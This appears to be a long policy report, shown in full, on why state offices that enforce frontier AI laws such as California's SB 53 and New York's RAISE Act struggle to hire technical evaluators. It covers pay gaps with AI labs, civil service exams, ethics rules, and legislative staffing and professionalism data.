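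Living costs could matter more, at least in New York. The assistant directors may work in Albany. If living there costs 30% less than in San Francisco, a salary of $144,209 buys as much as $206,000 would in San Francisco, and the salary ratio falls from 1.8 to 1.3. That is a real improvement for anyone who wants to live in Albany. In New York City, the $4,000 supplement is only about 3% of salary, so it offsets little of the higher cost of living. California's technical adviser can work in Los Angeles, Oakland, San Francisco or San Diego, which are all expensive, so adjusting for living costs doesn't narrow California's gap.

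### Nonprofits and universities

The states may find it easier to recruit from organizations that don't issue shares. Evaluation nonprofits such as METR, which tests frontier models, employ people with the experience states need. These nonprofits compete with labs for staff, so they probably pay more than universities. CCST's range of $190,000 to $220,000 indicates what a nonprofit thinks it must pay someone senior. By that measure, a nonprofit expert would take a pay cut of at least $37,000 to become California's technical adviser, but could become New York's deputy director at roughly the same salary.

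Universities look even more promising, especially for people early in their careers. CCST also runs a fellowship that places people with PhDs in California's government, in fields including AI and cybersecurity. It paid its 2026 fellows $68,640 plus health benefits. A fellow who moved into the technical adviser's job would get a raise of at least 66%, but might not be able to do the job immediately. The attorney general asked for three years of technical experience, and a new PhD who has published on language models might never have tested one for dangerous abilities.

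For a professor, the bigger worry may be losing an academic post. CCST says its Cal OES adviser may qualify for an exchange arrangement that keeps them more closely tied to their current institution. A professor could then spend a year in Sacramento and go back, so the pension and job security would be largely irrelevant. But the office would lose its expert after a year or two, soon after they had learned how the filings work.

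New York's notices also mention federal student loan forgiveness. A borrower who makes 120 monthly payments while working full-time for a government or nonprofit can have the remaining balance canceled. This could be worth a lot to a young lawyer with large debts who is choosing between the state and a lab. But the benefit gives the state no advantage over a nonprofit or a public university, where work also counts toward forgiveness.

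### The cost of working tools

Lab researchers also get to use large amounts of AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) puts its median researcher's use at $2,400 a day at list prices, or $528,000 over a year of 44 five-day weeks. This is almost twice the $275,000 cost of a Department of Justice position and more than three times the technical adviser's top salary. Cal OES's $618,000 SB 53 budget would cover about 14 months of AI use for one such researcher.

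The comparison exaggerates the difference in cost because OpenAI uses its own models and doesn't pay list prices for them. A state would have to pay list prices or negotiate a discount with a company it regulates.

It also exaggerates what a state evaluator needs. OpenAI's researchers use agents all day to write code and run experiments, but someone who reads safety frameworks could get a lot of help from $50 worth of AI a day, or $11,000 a year. Rerunning simple tests would be affordable too. If Larkspur's 200 biology problems cost $2 per attempt, five attempts at each would cost $2,000, or $40,000 for 20 model releases. Tests in which an agent works for hours on a simulated network would cost more. At $200 a run and 100 runs per model, testing 20 releases would cost $400,000, which DIGIT could afford but Cal OES could not.

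State offices would face some constraints in using AI that labs don't. An official can't simply paste a confidential internal-use summary into a commercial chatbot. An office that used OpenAI's model to look for flaws in OpenAI's filings would be relying on the company's product to criticize the company. It could use a competitor's model or run an open-weight model on its own computers, though setting up the open-weight model would take some technical skill.

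Better tools may help states recruit engineers even where the work doesn't strictly require them. An engineer used to directing dozens of AI agents might find a state laptop and a basic AI subscription frustrating. Providing better tools would be cheap compared with matching a lab's stock compensation.

### Do the states need people whom labs pay this much?

Most of these comparisons are open to the objection that states need competent readers, while the labs' largest pay packages go to star researchers. Kabir mentions a researcher whom Meta reportedly recruited for more than $1 billion and who left after a year. A state office doesn't need someone with that researcher's skills to check whether a safety framework covers all ten subjects, or even to notice that a test had only 20 problems.

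Ordinary AI jobs pay far less than jobs at frontier labs. MobiusEngine Jobs' *AI jobs post a median $170,500 a year* analyzed 7,492 US postings for AI and data jobs from autumn 2026, using the midpoint of each advertised salary range. The median was $170,500 for jobs with titles such as "AI engineer" and $205,000 for machine-learning engineers. For AI titles, the median was $147,000 with two to five years of experience and $198,925 with ten or more. Only 44% of the postings in these categories gave a salary, so the medians could be too high or too low.

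By this measure, the states look much more competitive. The technical adviser needs three years of experience, and the $147,000 median for that level is 1.1 times the midpoint of the state's range and 1.3 times the starting salary of $114,000. DIGIT asks for ten years of experience for its assistant director for policy, which gives a ratio of 1.4. However, a PhD can substitute for seven of those years, and ordinary jobs would pay a candidate with a PhD and three years of work in AI around $147,000, almost exactly what DIGIT offers. Banks aren't far ahead either. McMurray found that JPMorgan paid its visa-sponsored machine-learning staff an average of $175,000.

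Much of the objection is right. For far less than $1.28 million, a state can probably hire someone who understands how language models work, can calculate a confidence interval and will notice when a test used different tools from the product.

It is less convincing about the harder parts of judging evidence. MobiusEngine Jobs' AI titles mostly cover people who build AI applications for businesses. A good engineer in one of these jobs may have no experience with elicitation or test recognition, the two Larkspur questions on which a lawyer most needed expert help. People with that experience tend to work at frontier labs, evaluation nonprofits or government testing bodies, and their other job options pay more than the typical AI job. CCST's notice supports this, because it asks for experience with frontier models and offers a top salary of $220,000 or more.

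An office could instead hire a competent engineer and let them learn on the job, but a lab might then hire them away. After two years of reading every developer's filings, the engineer would be much more attractive to a lab and could perhaps double their salary and receive stock as well. If an evaluator takes a year to become useful and leaves after two, the office needs two employees to have one useful evaluator at any time. The second position costs another $275,000 a year, so the office could give an experienced evaluator a very large raise and still save money if that persuaded them to stay.

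For a single expert, the raise might not have to be so large. Raising the salary from the top of the technical adviser's range to the bottom of CCST's would cost $37,000 a year, and raising it to Anthropic's average visa salary would cost $111,000. Neither raise would match a lab's stock, but some people will accept less for public service once the salary is reasonable. DIGIT could easily cover the larger raise from its $10.4 million budget, and California's Department of Justice could probably cover it from its $2.2 million. But if the adviser's job is in an ordinary civil service classification, the office can't pay more than the top of the range, even if it has the money.

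## Hiring rules and surveys of officials: why posts are hard to fill

The job of technical adviser to California's attorney general on SB 53 is probably in an ordinary civil service classification, since the advertised salary matches the range for an Information Technology Specialist III. The California Department of Cannabis Control's *Senior Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Web Application Developer*, a 2025 notice for a job in that classification, lists $9,507 to $12,740 a month, or about $114,000 to $153,000 a year. If the adviser's job is in the same classification, someone who can judge a test of biological weapons knowledge has to apply under rules written mainly for people who run the state's computer systems.

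### An engineer applies in California

Dana, an invented candidate, has a biology degree and has worked for four years at a frontier lab, where she designs tests of whether models can help someone make a pathogen. She learned machine-learning engineering mostly on the job. She could judge Larkspur's answers on elicitation and test recognition better than almost anyone in state government, and she would like to work for the state.

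California's constitution requires the state to base permanent civil service appointments on merit, measured by competitive examination. Applicants must meet minimum qualifications before they take the exam. CalHR's *Information Technology Specialist 2* (2023), an exam notice from the state's human resources department, covers the classification one level below the adviser's. It requires five years of IT experience, including one in a lead or expert role. A degree can replace four of those years, but only if it included at least 15 semester units of IT or closely related courses. Dana took two programming courses worth eight units, so her degree doesn't count and she is a year short. A computer science graduate with one year in an expert role would qualify.

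Personnel staff can apply these rules quite mechanically. The state's Department of General Services (DGS) has a flowchart for counting a candidate's years and coursework, and one possible result is "most likely not eligible for appointment."

The attorney general's office also asked applicants for the technical adviser job how many years of experience they had in various areas. People promoting the job in spring 2026 warned that the form could reject applicants automatically. They advised candidates to count their experience generously, including the years of a PhD, and an advocacy group offered to help anyone rejected. The warning came from supporters of the law, not from the state, and it is weak evidence of how many good candidates the office lost this way. But if it was accurate, the form favored applicants who had heard the advice, even though the hiring system is meant to reward merit.

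Suppose Dana meets the minimum qualifications. Go Government's *Application Process in the State of California*, a guide for job seekers, says that most state jobs require an exam and that nobody will review her application if she skips it. The exam for an Information Technology Specialist 2 only evaluates the applicant's training and experience. The exam notice lists 16 areas of knowledge and 26 abilities to be measured, including project management, training users and interpreting audit findings, but not machine learning or statistics. Dana needs 70% to pass, and if she fails she has to wait 12 months to try again.

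Passing the exam puts Dana on an eligible list for a year, ranked by score. Departments can typically appoint only people in the top three ranks, according to the Office of the State Public Defender's *Careers & Fellowship* page. Veterans who pass go straight into the top rank, and departments must use any lists of current employees seeking promotion before lists open to the public. If Dana is in the fourth rank, a manager who wants to hire her may be unable to.

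She then applies for the specific job, usually with written answers to a set of questions. If her answers are good enough, she gets an interview, which may be her first chance to explain her work to someone who understands it.

A job offer can still fall through because of residency or visa rules. *Data Protection Specialist*, a state IT notice copied on Mediabistro, requires the person hired to live in California by the time of appointment and rules out visa sponsorship. An evaluator at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government body that tests frontier models, would need to move before then and already have permission to work. Someone from its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), would have no visa problem but would still have to take the exam, because federal employees can't transfer into California's civil service, according to Go Government.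 Most newcomers also start at the bottom of the pay range.

A state can lose most of its good candidates even if no single hiring step eliminates many of them. A candidate with an 80% chance of getting through each of five steps (minimum qualifications, exam, ranking, interview and offer) has only a 33% chance of getting the job.

In July 2026, the California Governor's Office (2026) announced a new hiring process meant to remove bureaucratic hurdles while keeping the constitutional merit rule. Managers had spent an average of 24 hours screening applicants for each job, and according to Abridged's *California recruits thousands of state workers a year*, the new process cuts this by 85%, or about 20 hours. The change probably shortens candidates' waits much less, because they also include the exam, interviews and approvals.

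The change to the eligibility rules would help Dana most. California Globe reports that the state is combining similar job titles and updating its longstanding college credit requirements. Departments can still use other merit-based methods, so they don't have to adopt the whole approach (McGraw, 2026).

### How New York hires

New York's constitution requires appointments based on merit and fitness, which the state must determine by competitive examination "as far as practicable," a phrase that allows exceptions. Jobs in the competitive class normally require an exam, and managers have traditionally had to choose from the three highest scorers who would accept the job. Jobs in the exempt class have no exam, usually because they involve a close working relationship with a senior official.

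DIGIT's two assistant director jobs are exempt, so Dana wouldn't need to take an exam for them. But she has four years of experience and no PhD, and the policy job requires ten years. The technology behind today's language models dates from 2017, so nobody has ten years of experience evaluating them. The requirement makes more sense for a manager than for the "AI experts" the assistant director will manage, and DIGIT could require less experience for the expert jobs.

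In 2023, New York also began letting agencies fill many competitive jobs without exams, through a temporary program called NY HELPS. The state created the program because of widespread vacancies, not AI. It first covered mainly health and safety jobs and later expanded much more widely. New employees still had to meet the minimum qualifications, but they could later gain permanent status without an exam. A similar exception for model evaluators would help candidates who have the required years of experience but would score badly on a general IT exam.

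### Ways around the usual process

California has several ways to hire someone like Dana, each with a drawback.

| Route | Exam | Length | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment by the governor | None | As long as the governor wants | Available only for jobs exempt from the civil service |
| Limited-term civil service job | Usual exam and list | Usually up to two years | Little job security |
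| Temporary appointment | None | Nine months in any twelve | Allowed only if no eligible list exists |
| Placement by a nonprofit | None | Set by agreement | Depends on continued funding |
| New job classification | Can be written for the job | Permanent | Slow to create |

Governor's appointments are the most flexible. The notice for ODI's chief AI engineer lists desirable qualifications instead of minimum ones, and encourages people who lack some of them to apply. This route suits Cal OES better than the attorney general, who is elected separately and has only a few exempt appointments for a department of about 6,000 positions.

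A state can also recruit from industry this way. GovTech's *Illinois’ First Chief AI Officer Is From the Private Sector* (2026) reports that Illinois created the post in 2025 and filled it with Kader Sakkaria. That is encouraging, but the post is senior and concerns how Illinois itself uses AI, and a junior evaluator's job would carry less prestige.

Limited-term jobs are useful when an office has only temporary funding. The California Department of Justice's *Current DAG Vacancies* (2026), a June list of attorney jobs, includes a limited-term position in antitrust. It also shows that the department considers candidates from several pay grades for the same vacancy. If technical vacancies were also open to several pay grades, a manager could hire either a promising junior engineer or an expensive senior one, depending on who applied.

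For SB 53, California has most clearly used the nonprofit route. CCST's *Program Associate (AI Science Residency Program)* describes a program that places AI science advisors and senior AI fellows in Cal OES and the Department of Technology. Applicants for the Cal OES advisor's job sent CCST a cover letter, a CV and three references. CCST's *AI Science Advisor* (2026), posted on April 12, listed a May start for the Department of Technology job, so CCST evidently hoped to hire within weeks. But the job ends in June 2027 unless there is money to extend it, so an advisor who started on time would be there for at most one full year of filings.

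Creating a classification for model evaluators would solve the problem more permanently. One state AI official interviewed for Govern For America's *AI x Talent* (2025) described having to add classifications for data scientists, data engineers and other roles while building up the state's data work over seven years. That effort makes sense for a job that dozens of departments need, but it is harder to justify for two or three evaluators.

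An office can also promote from within, as New York's attorney general did in choosing Cristy Phillips to lead ASSET, according to StateScoop. Phillips knows the office and its investigators, but ASSET still has to find machine-learning expertise elsewhere.

### Lab shares and later jobs

If California hires Dana, she will still own shares in her former employer. California's Political Reform Act bars state officials from taking part in decisions that could foreseeably have a material effect on their finances, and an investment of $2,000 or more in a company counts as a financial interest. Dana could keep her shares and stay out of decisions about that company, or sell them.

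Recusal would work badly in a small office. If six large developers send filings to the state, Dana could read five companies' filings, but nobody else could competently read those from the company she knows best. Hiring a second evaluator from a different lab would fix this but would require another position.

Selling the stock can also be difficult. Anthropic's employees, for example, could sell only part of theirs when the company went public. Federal officials who have to sell can often defer the capital gains tax, but state officials can't. If someone sold millions of dollars in shares that cost almost nothing, federal and California taxes could take more than a third of the proceeds. Dana would owe tax whenever she sold, so she mainly loses the choice of when to sell.

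Her old salary is less of a problem, because California generally disregards wages that a former employer paid before an official took office, as long as the official didn't expect to return. A researcher on two years' leave from a lab does expect to return, so she might have to avoid working on that lab's filings throughout the leave. This makes borrowing staff from labs much less useful than borrowing them from universities.

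California's limits on later employment would probably bother Dana very little, because she could go straight back to a lab to run experiments. For a year after leaving her agency, she couldn't take money to lobby it, and she could never switch sides in a legal proceeding she had worked on.

New York's limits are stricter. For two years, a former state employee can't appear before their old agency or take pay for services connected with a matter before it. Evaluators at a lab produce results that the company later summarizes for DIGIT, so a former DIGIT evaluator might have to avoid evaluation work there, even if it is what they do best, depending on how the state interprets the rule. The restriction reduces the temptation to go easy on a future employer, but it could also discourage lab staff from spending a couple of years in government.

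### Why states have merit rules

States introduced civil service exams to stop politicians from giving jobs to their supporters. New York passed the first state civil service law in 1883, two years after a disappointed office seeker shot President James Garfield. Patronage would be a serious problem in frontier AI regulation too. A governor who wanted to please AI companies could appoint an evaluator who would overlook problems with their tests. Competitive exams make such appointments harder. Protection from dismissal, which exempt staff don't have, makes it safer for an evaluator to conclude that a powerful company's safety claim is false.

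The California State Personnel Board also checks that departments follow the rules. Its *SPB Compliance Review* (2025) examined the State Controller's Office's exams, appointments, pay and contracts for outside services, and found that the exams complied with civil service law.

This is a good argument for choosing people competitively, but it doesn't justify measuring merit in years and course units. An office could give every applicant an invented transparency report, like Larkspur's, and score them on how many of its weaknesses they find. Dana would do very well, and a governor's unqualified friend would do badly. The state already has some freedom to do this, since CalCareers' *3 Steps To A State Job* says assessments can take many forms, including interviews. The main difficulty is that someone who understands model evaluations has to write and grade the test. An advisor from CCST could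 do that for the first few hires.

### What state officials report

The National Association of State Chief Information Officers (NASCIO) surveyed 33 states and territories for its November 17, 2026 report on AI officials. According to StateScoop's *As states move quickly to govern AI, dedicated oversight remains a challenge* (2026), 75% of respondents named insufficient staffing as one of their biggest challenges, and 56% had no dedicated AI budget. NASCIO also counted at least 46 states with someone responsible for directing AI, and 25 where that person's title includes "AI". Of the respondents, 76% were the first to hold their role.

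The percentages represent only about 25 and 18 respondents. Officials who reported "insufficient staffing" might have had no money for a position, might have advertised one and found nobody suitable, or might simply have wanted a larger team. With more than half lacking a dedicated budget, many of these officials probably had trouble getting positions to fill.

A bigger limitation is that the survey covers states' own use of AI, such as whether an agency may deploy a chatbot. Among respondents, 83% had a process for agencies to propose uses of AI, and only 44% could set statewide AI policies on their own. Hardly any of this work involves judging a frontier developer's safety claims. The survey is decent evidence that state governments are short of AI staff in general, but weak evidence about Cal OES or DIGIT, which have dedicated funding.

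Surveys of other state technology officials have the same limitation. Workforce problems were a common theme in NASCIO's *The 2025 State CIO Survey* (2025), along with old computer systems and lack of funding. The 51 chief information officers who responded had a median tenure of just over two years, according to NASCIO's *State CIOs Navigate Through Uncertainty* (2025). An officer who starts creating a new job classification may therefore leave before anyone fills it. The Beeck Center's *The 2025 State Chief Data Officer Survey* (2025) found budgets from $325,000 to $25 million among the 27 data officers it covered, while six reported no budget.

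Specialist teams can grow, though. NASCIO's *The 2026 State Chief Privacy Officer Survey* (2026) found that 43% of the 28 privacy officers who took part had privacy staff reporting to them, up from 35% in 2024. Their median team had three people, about as many as an office would need to judge frontier developers' evidence.

Vacancy data are harder to apply. At a hearing recorded by CalMatters, California legislator Gregg Hart said an audit of the state office that handles wage theft claims had found vacancy rates as high as 45% in some field offices and a backlog of 47,000 claims. Those were the worst offices, and they don't compete with AI labs for staff, but they show that a California agency can have many authorized positions empty even when the work is important. In a two-person team like the one at Cal OES, one resignation produces a 50% vacancy rate.

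The most relevant example of time to hire is still Marc Gilman's job at DIGIT, where five and a half months passed between the application deadline and the announcement of his appointment. A lab could interview an engineer, hire them and have them at work well within that time.

### Plenty of young applicants, few new PhDs

Govern For America, a nonprofit that places recent graduates in state and local government, interviewed 15 experts on public-sector technology and officials from 13 states between September 2024 and March 2025. It also held a focus group with career advisers from 11 universities. Its main finding about recruitment was that more young people with technical skills want government jobs than there are jobs for them.

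In a survey of about 2,700 students, 7.4% of graduates' job applications in 2024 went to government, up from 5.5% in 2023. Those figures cover graduates in general, not people who can train a neural network, and the technology job market has changed since. Govern For America's explanation of why states miss out on graduates is plausible, though it recommends fellowships as a solution and runs one itself. All the universities had federal agencies at their career fairs, but only four had relationships with state or local governments. States also tend to recruit after private companies have made their offers.

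Regulators may have a hiring advantage over state IT departments. One interviewee complained that more people imagine a career regulating AI than deploying it in government. That makes hiring harder for IT departments, but it suggests that Cal OES and DIGIT could attract graduates who would ignore a job deploying AI at another agency.

Graduates also need supervision. Officials worried about the time senior staff would spend on mentoring, and one said that new IT employees had usually needed five years to be successful. An experienced evaluator who spent one day a week mentoring each of two graduates would use 40% of their own time, or about 18 of their 44 working weeks. An office with no experienced evaluator would have nobody to mentor graduates, but it could at least try people out easily, because California's departments can hire students and interns without an exam.

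New PhDs need less training but rarely choose government. Stanford University's 2023 AI Index found that about 65% of new AI PhDs from US and Canadian universities in 2021 went into industry, and only 0.7% into government. Those universities produced a few hundred AI PhDs a year, so 0.7% was probably two or three people across all levels of government. The figure is old and counts only first jobs, so it omits anyone who later moved from a lab to government. If California and New York each hired one more new PhD in a year, they would nearly double the 2021 number.

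## Data on legislatures: short sessions, low pay and few staff

Legislators write the definitions in an AI law, fund the jobs it creates and can change many of the rules that make those jobs hard to fill. They are also supposed to check whether the agency in charge did its work. Some legislators have far more time and help for these tasks than others. California has roughly 20 staff per legislator, while Wyoming has about one at most.

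### Full-time, hybrid and part-time legislatures

The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), which serves legislators and their staff, sorts legislatures by how much time members spend on the job, what they earn and how many staff they have. In the table, the time estimates come from NCSL's *Full- and Part-Time Legislatures* (2024) and the salaries from NCSL's *Legislator Income and State Income/Cost of Living* (2024). The staff numbers come from the advocacy group State Innovation Exchange's report *The State of State Legislatures*, which uses NCSL's data and categories.

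| Category | Share of a full-time job | Average salary | Average staff | Staff per legislator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time | 84% | $89,608 | 1,198 | 7.9 |
| Hybrid | 74% | $42,753 | 622 | 4.6 |
| Part-time | 57% | $21,217 | 230 | 1.7 |

The time estimates come from a 2014 survey of legislators and include time spent campaigning, so they are old and probably too high for this purpose. The staff numbers include people who work only during the session. Between sessions, the average part-time legislature has less than one staff member per legislator, according to State Innovation Exchange. Members of Congress have about 37 staff each.

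Some states don't fit their category well. NCSL classifies Texas as a hybrid, but Texas pays its legislators $7,200 a year, about a third of the part-time average. Its regular session lasts at most 140 days every two years. The average state session is 120 days, according to Williams's *Overview of Legislative Staff and Staffing Structures*, and 11 states set no limit on session length.

### Squire's index

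Most political scientists who want a number instead of a category use an index created by Peverill Squire of the University of Missouri. In the 2010s, 69% of publications that used a measure of legislative professionalism chose this one, according to *Comparing Three Measures of Legislative Professionalism*. The index divides a state's member pay, days in session and staff per legislator by the figures for Congress, then averages the three ratios (Squire 2023, *A Squire Index Update*). A score of 1 means that a legislature matches Congress on average across the three measures.

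The next table compares four states, using pay from Ballotpedia's *Comparison of state legislative salaries* (2025), staff numbers from NCSL's 2021 census, and Wyoming's session limit from Squire (2017).

| | California | New York | Texas | Wyoming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category | Full-time | Full-time | Hybrid | Part-time |
| Member pay | $132,703 a year | $142,000 a year | $7,200 a year | $150 a day |
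| Session limit | September 12 in odd years, August 31 in even years | None | 140 days every two years | 40 legislative days in odd years, 20 in even years |
| Staff during session | 2,000–3,000 | 2,000–3,000 | 1,000–2,000 | 25–99 |
| Days in session ÷ Congress | 0.83 | 1.05 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Average of pay and staff ratios | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Squire score, 2021 | 0.732 | 0.699 | 0.215 | 0.071 |

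Squire also publishes a score that leaves out days in session, which can be used to calculate the missing ratios. Texas scores 0.182 on that version, so its pay and staff ratios total 0.364. Its $7,200 salary is about 4% of the $174,000 that members of Congress earn, which leaves about 0.32 for staff. The median state's staff ratio is only 0.10. Texas therefore has plenty of staff by state standards, and its overall score is low mainly because it pays members little and meets rarely.

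Wyoming's legislature has short sessions, low pay and few staff. Its 2025 session lasted just over seven weeks, from January 14 to March 6, according to NCSL (2025). By comparison, California's SB 53 took five weeks to get from its July 2025 amendments to its August hearing in the Assembly Appropriations Committee.

Days in session are the least reliable part of the index. Some states report only the dates their session opened and closed, so a legislature that stays formally open all year can get credit for weeks when hardly anyone met. Ohio's score rose from 0.357 in 2015 to 0.641 in 2021, and days in session account for about three-quarters of the 2021 total.

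The index also counts staff but does not measure their expertise. A legislature could match Congress on all three measures and still have nobody who has run a model evaluation. The index is better at predicting which states will have the time and people to develop that expertise. States' relative scores rarely change much, and the 2021 scores have a correlation of 0.83 with those from 1979.

### What legislative staff do for an AI law

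Staff who draft a frontier AI law have to decide which companies it covers. A revenue threshold has to count affiliates, or a company could put its model in a subsidiary with no sales. A good lawyer would probably spot this problem. For a computing threshold, staff must decide whether to include the computing used to improve a model after its initial training, which is easier for someone who knows how labs train models.

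Staff also estimate what the law will cost. Annika Carlson, who analyzed SB 53 for the Assembly Committee on Appropriations, reported the Department of Justice's request for eight positions and an estimate of $2.5 million for planning a public computing cluster. She noted that the agency responsible for the cluster couldn't break down its estimate, and that the bill didn't clearly specify who would enforce its whistleblower protections. This work is useful and requires no knowledge of machine learning, but an analyst who wanted to challenge the eight positions, or ask why none was clearly for a model evaluator, would need some idea of how people read a safety framework.

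Once the law is in force, staff help legislators question the agency. When Cal OES submits its first annual findings on safety incidents, a well-prepared committee could ask how many reports the agency received, how many it decided were not critical safety incidents, and who made those decisions.

California's Legislature will also have to pass a bill each time a definition in SB 53 goes out of date. An earlier version let the attorney general change the definition of a large developer by regulation, but under the final law the Department of Technology only recommends changes. California can pass such a bill every year. If Texas passed a similar law in May 2027, its legislature couldn't revise the law until January 2029 unless the governor called a special session.

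There seems to be no published count of technically trained staff on the California and New York committees that handle AI bills. NCSL's census counts permanent and session-only staff separately and collects data on partisan staff, but it doesn't record what staff members studied. Specialist teams in legislatures are often small. Williams lists 15 analysts in Colorado's budget office, 15 in Utah's and 25 in Wisconsin's, and those teams cover their states' whole budgets. A committee that considers a few AI bills a year would struggle to justify even one full-time evaluator.

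Fellowships add some staff with scientific training. The nonprofit CCST's fellowship places up to 15 people with PhDs each year in the Assembly, the Senate, state agencies or the governor's offices. Applicants need no policy experience, according to a notice from the Vanderbilt School of Medicine. If ten of the 15 went to the Legislature, there would be one for every 12 legislators, and they would have to cover water, wildfire and public health as well as AI. The fellowship lasts a year, so a fellow who helped draft an AI law might be gone before the first filings under it arrived.

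California's code of ethics generally bars legislators and their employees from taking outside pay or gifts for legislative work. It exempts the services of California Council on Science and Technology (CCST) fellows whom a rules committee has authorized, according to the California Legislature's *California Council on Science and Technology Policy Fellows* (2023). Private donors also support CCST's work on AI, which includes an academy for policymakers. CCST's *Launching the Legislative Academy on AI to Support California Policymakers* names Irwin Jacobs, a co-founder of the chip company Qualcomm, as the initial donor. His donation is a much weaker tie than a frontier lab paying for the training would be, but legislators should still know about it.

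### Studies of thin staffing

The best-developed research looks at whether legislatures with fewer resources copy more of their laws. Jansa, Hansen and Gray (2018), in *Copy and Paste Lawmaking*, collected nearly 400 bills on 12 policies that spread between states from 1982 to 2014. They measured copying with cosine similarity, a method for detecting plagiarism that compares how often two texts use each word. If A and B are the word counts of two bills, the score is:

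Σ AᵢBᵢ ÷ (√Σ Aᵢ² × √Σ Bᵢ²)

Suppose one tiny bill uses "developer" three times and "risk" four times, and another uses "developer" four times and "risk" three times. The score is (12 + 12) ÷ (5 × 5), or 0.96, even though their sentences might be completely different. Jansa and colleagues multiplied scores by 100, compared each law with those of all earlier adopters and kept the highest score. For example, Indiana's law on the safe surrender of infants scored 71.2 against the law Texas had passed a year earlier.

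The model first estimated which states would adopt a policy, then how much text the adopters would copy. On a 100-point scale, it predicted a score 20.7 points lower in California than in New Hampshire, which has the least professional legislature. With a different index of professionalism, the gap was about 14 points.

It is less clear that staff are the reason. In a model that included staff spending, session length and member pay together, only staff spending had a statistically significant effect. The effect was not significant in a version of the model with weaker assumptions about the data. Professional legislatures also tend to be in large, wealthy states, which differ from New Hampshire in many other ways.

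Copying can introduce mistakes. Missouri's governor once vetoed a bill because it cited the wrong federal statute, an error legislators had copied from an interest group's model bill. Copying may also make policies less effective. Jansa told Route Fifty (2022), a news site about state and local government, that more copying was associated with about a 12% reduction in success. That research covered policies on vaping, bullying and organ donation, where researchers can count outcomes such as registered donors, but nobody has a comparable count of prevented AI catastrophes.

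A later study makes these findings harder to apply to AI. Hansen and Jansa (2021), in *Complexity, Resources and Text Borrowing in State Legislatures*, examined 18 policies and again found that legislatures with more resources rewrote bills more on average. But for complex policies, low-resource legislatures rewrote bills at about the same rate as the others. Frontier AI law is complex, so a legislature with few resources might still put substantial effort into adapting SB 53. The similarity score can't distinguish helpful edits from harmful ones, so these findings don't show whether the changes would improve the law.

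Copying is also not necessarily a sign of weakness. New York has one of the best-staffed legislatures in the country, yet it deliberately brought the RAISE Act into line with SB 53 so developers do not have to write two different safety frameworks. A small edit can also matter more than pages of new wording. Lowering the computing threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵, for example, would cover many more models but hardly change the similarity score.

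The bills in both studies also predate modern language models. An aide with no legislative experience can now use one to produce an original-looking draft in minutes, so new wording is weaker evidence of careful work than it was in 2014. Checking whether the draft makes sense still requires someone who understands the subject.

There is less evidence about how well legislatures oversee agencies. Squire cites a 2022 study by Kroeger, which found that agency officials are more involved in writing bills in less professional legislatures. For AI, the office that reads filings might also write its own duties, and might keep them modest if it has no evaluator. Squire also cites research finding that more professional legislatures introduce more bills on scientific issues and are more likely to adopt complex regulations. That fits California and New York, but it doesn't show that their legislative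 staff will question Cal OES or DIGIT closely.

### Who helped write SB 53

In California, a bill's "author" is the legislator who introduces it, and its "sponsor" is usually an outside group that proposes or promotes it. Sponsors often help with the text, find witnesses and negotiate with opponents. Senator Scott Wiener authored SB 53. Its sponsors were Encode Justice, a youth-led group that campaigns on AI; Secure AI Project, a nonprofit focused on severe risks from AI; and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic policy. Opponents included the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology industry groups, Chamber of Progress and TechNet.

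Besides its sponsors' ideas, the bill drew on recommendations from an expert working group that Newsom had convened and on parts of SB 1047, Wiener's earlier AI bill, which Newsom had vetoed.

The sponsors were arguably a cheap and sensible source of expertise. The Legislature didn't have to hire a specialist for a bill it would debate for a few months. It heard from people who had thought about frontier AI for years, and from companies with strong reasons to look for mistakes in the sponsors' proposals. The sponsors didn't get everything in the bill they backed, because late amendments removed the yearly audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

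A less comfortable reading is that legislators had to choose between interested parties without being able to check either side's claims. If the sponsors say that a threshold covers only the most dangerous models and the industry says it will hurt startups, a legislature without the knowledge to judge who is right might split the difference, which is a poor way to set a technical standard.

Research on other policies gives some reason to worry about interest groups' influence. Writing for the London School of Economics' blog site (LSE, 2015), Jansa and Garrett reported that on two issues they studied, state legislators tended to base bills on interest groups' model legislation, not on other states' experiments. Even large legislatures face a lot of lobbying. Micheli (2025) reported that New York had 6,113 registered lobbyists in 2024, or about 29 per legislator, compared with 24 per member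 of Congress. That is at least two lobbyists for every legislative staff member, though most of the lobbyists presumably never work on AI.

The first reading seems more accurate for SB 53. Groups on both sides were organized and well informed, and the analysis for legislators named them. The sponsors have strong views about AI risk, but they don't sell AI models. Dependence would be more dangerous in a state where only one side took part. That is quite likely in a small state with no AI companies and a seven-week session.

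Outside groups will also be less useful to legislators now that the law is in force. Encode Justice can tell them what is wrong with a published safety framework, but it can't read the confidential risk summaries that developers send to Cal OES. Legislators will mostly have to rely on Cal OES's account of those summaries, so the office needs someone who understands them.

### What this means for other states

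The two states with frontier AI offices rank first and third on Squire's index. Illinois, whose frontier AI law starts in 2027, ranks tenth with a score of 0.331, above the median of 0.235 but less than half of California's. Three states are too few to show that a strong legislature is necessary, especially since California is home to most of the leading US labs and all three states are large. But if these states struggle to find one or two evaluators, a state like Wyoming will probably find it harder.

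A small state could still benefit from copying SB 53. Its attorney general could sue a developer for misleading statements, and copying text that California has already debated is safer than writing a new definition in seven weeks. The state would gain much less from requiring its own confidential filings, because developers already publish their frameworks and transparency reports, and another set of risk summaries would be useless to an office with nobody able to judge them.

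It would make more sense for small states to share both safety reports and the person who reads them. Narayan has proposed that New York share the reports it receives with other states. At the $275,000 that California's Department of Justice has budgeted per SB 53 position, ten states could each pay $27,500 to employ one evaluator. They would have to agree on who employs the evaluator, and New York would need to be satisfied that the other states could keep its reports confidential.

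## Case records: how state offices have handled AI safety work, alone and with outside experts

Since January 2026, Cal OES has been responsible for receiving incident reports and risk summaries from frontier developers. It hasn't published how many it has received or whether it has asked any developer follow-up questions. At a hearing in August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53," according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

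### What the offices have done

Cal OES must send its first report to the Legislature by January 1, 2027, but the report may not contain much. The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires the office to leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Someone with security experience should decide which details of an incident would help an attacker, because a cautious lawyer without that help will probably cut too much.

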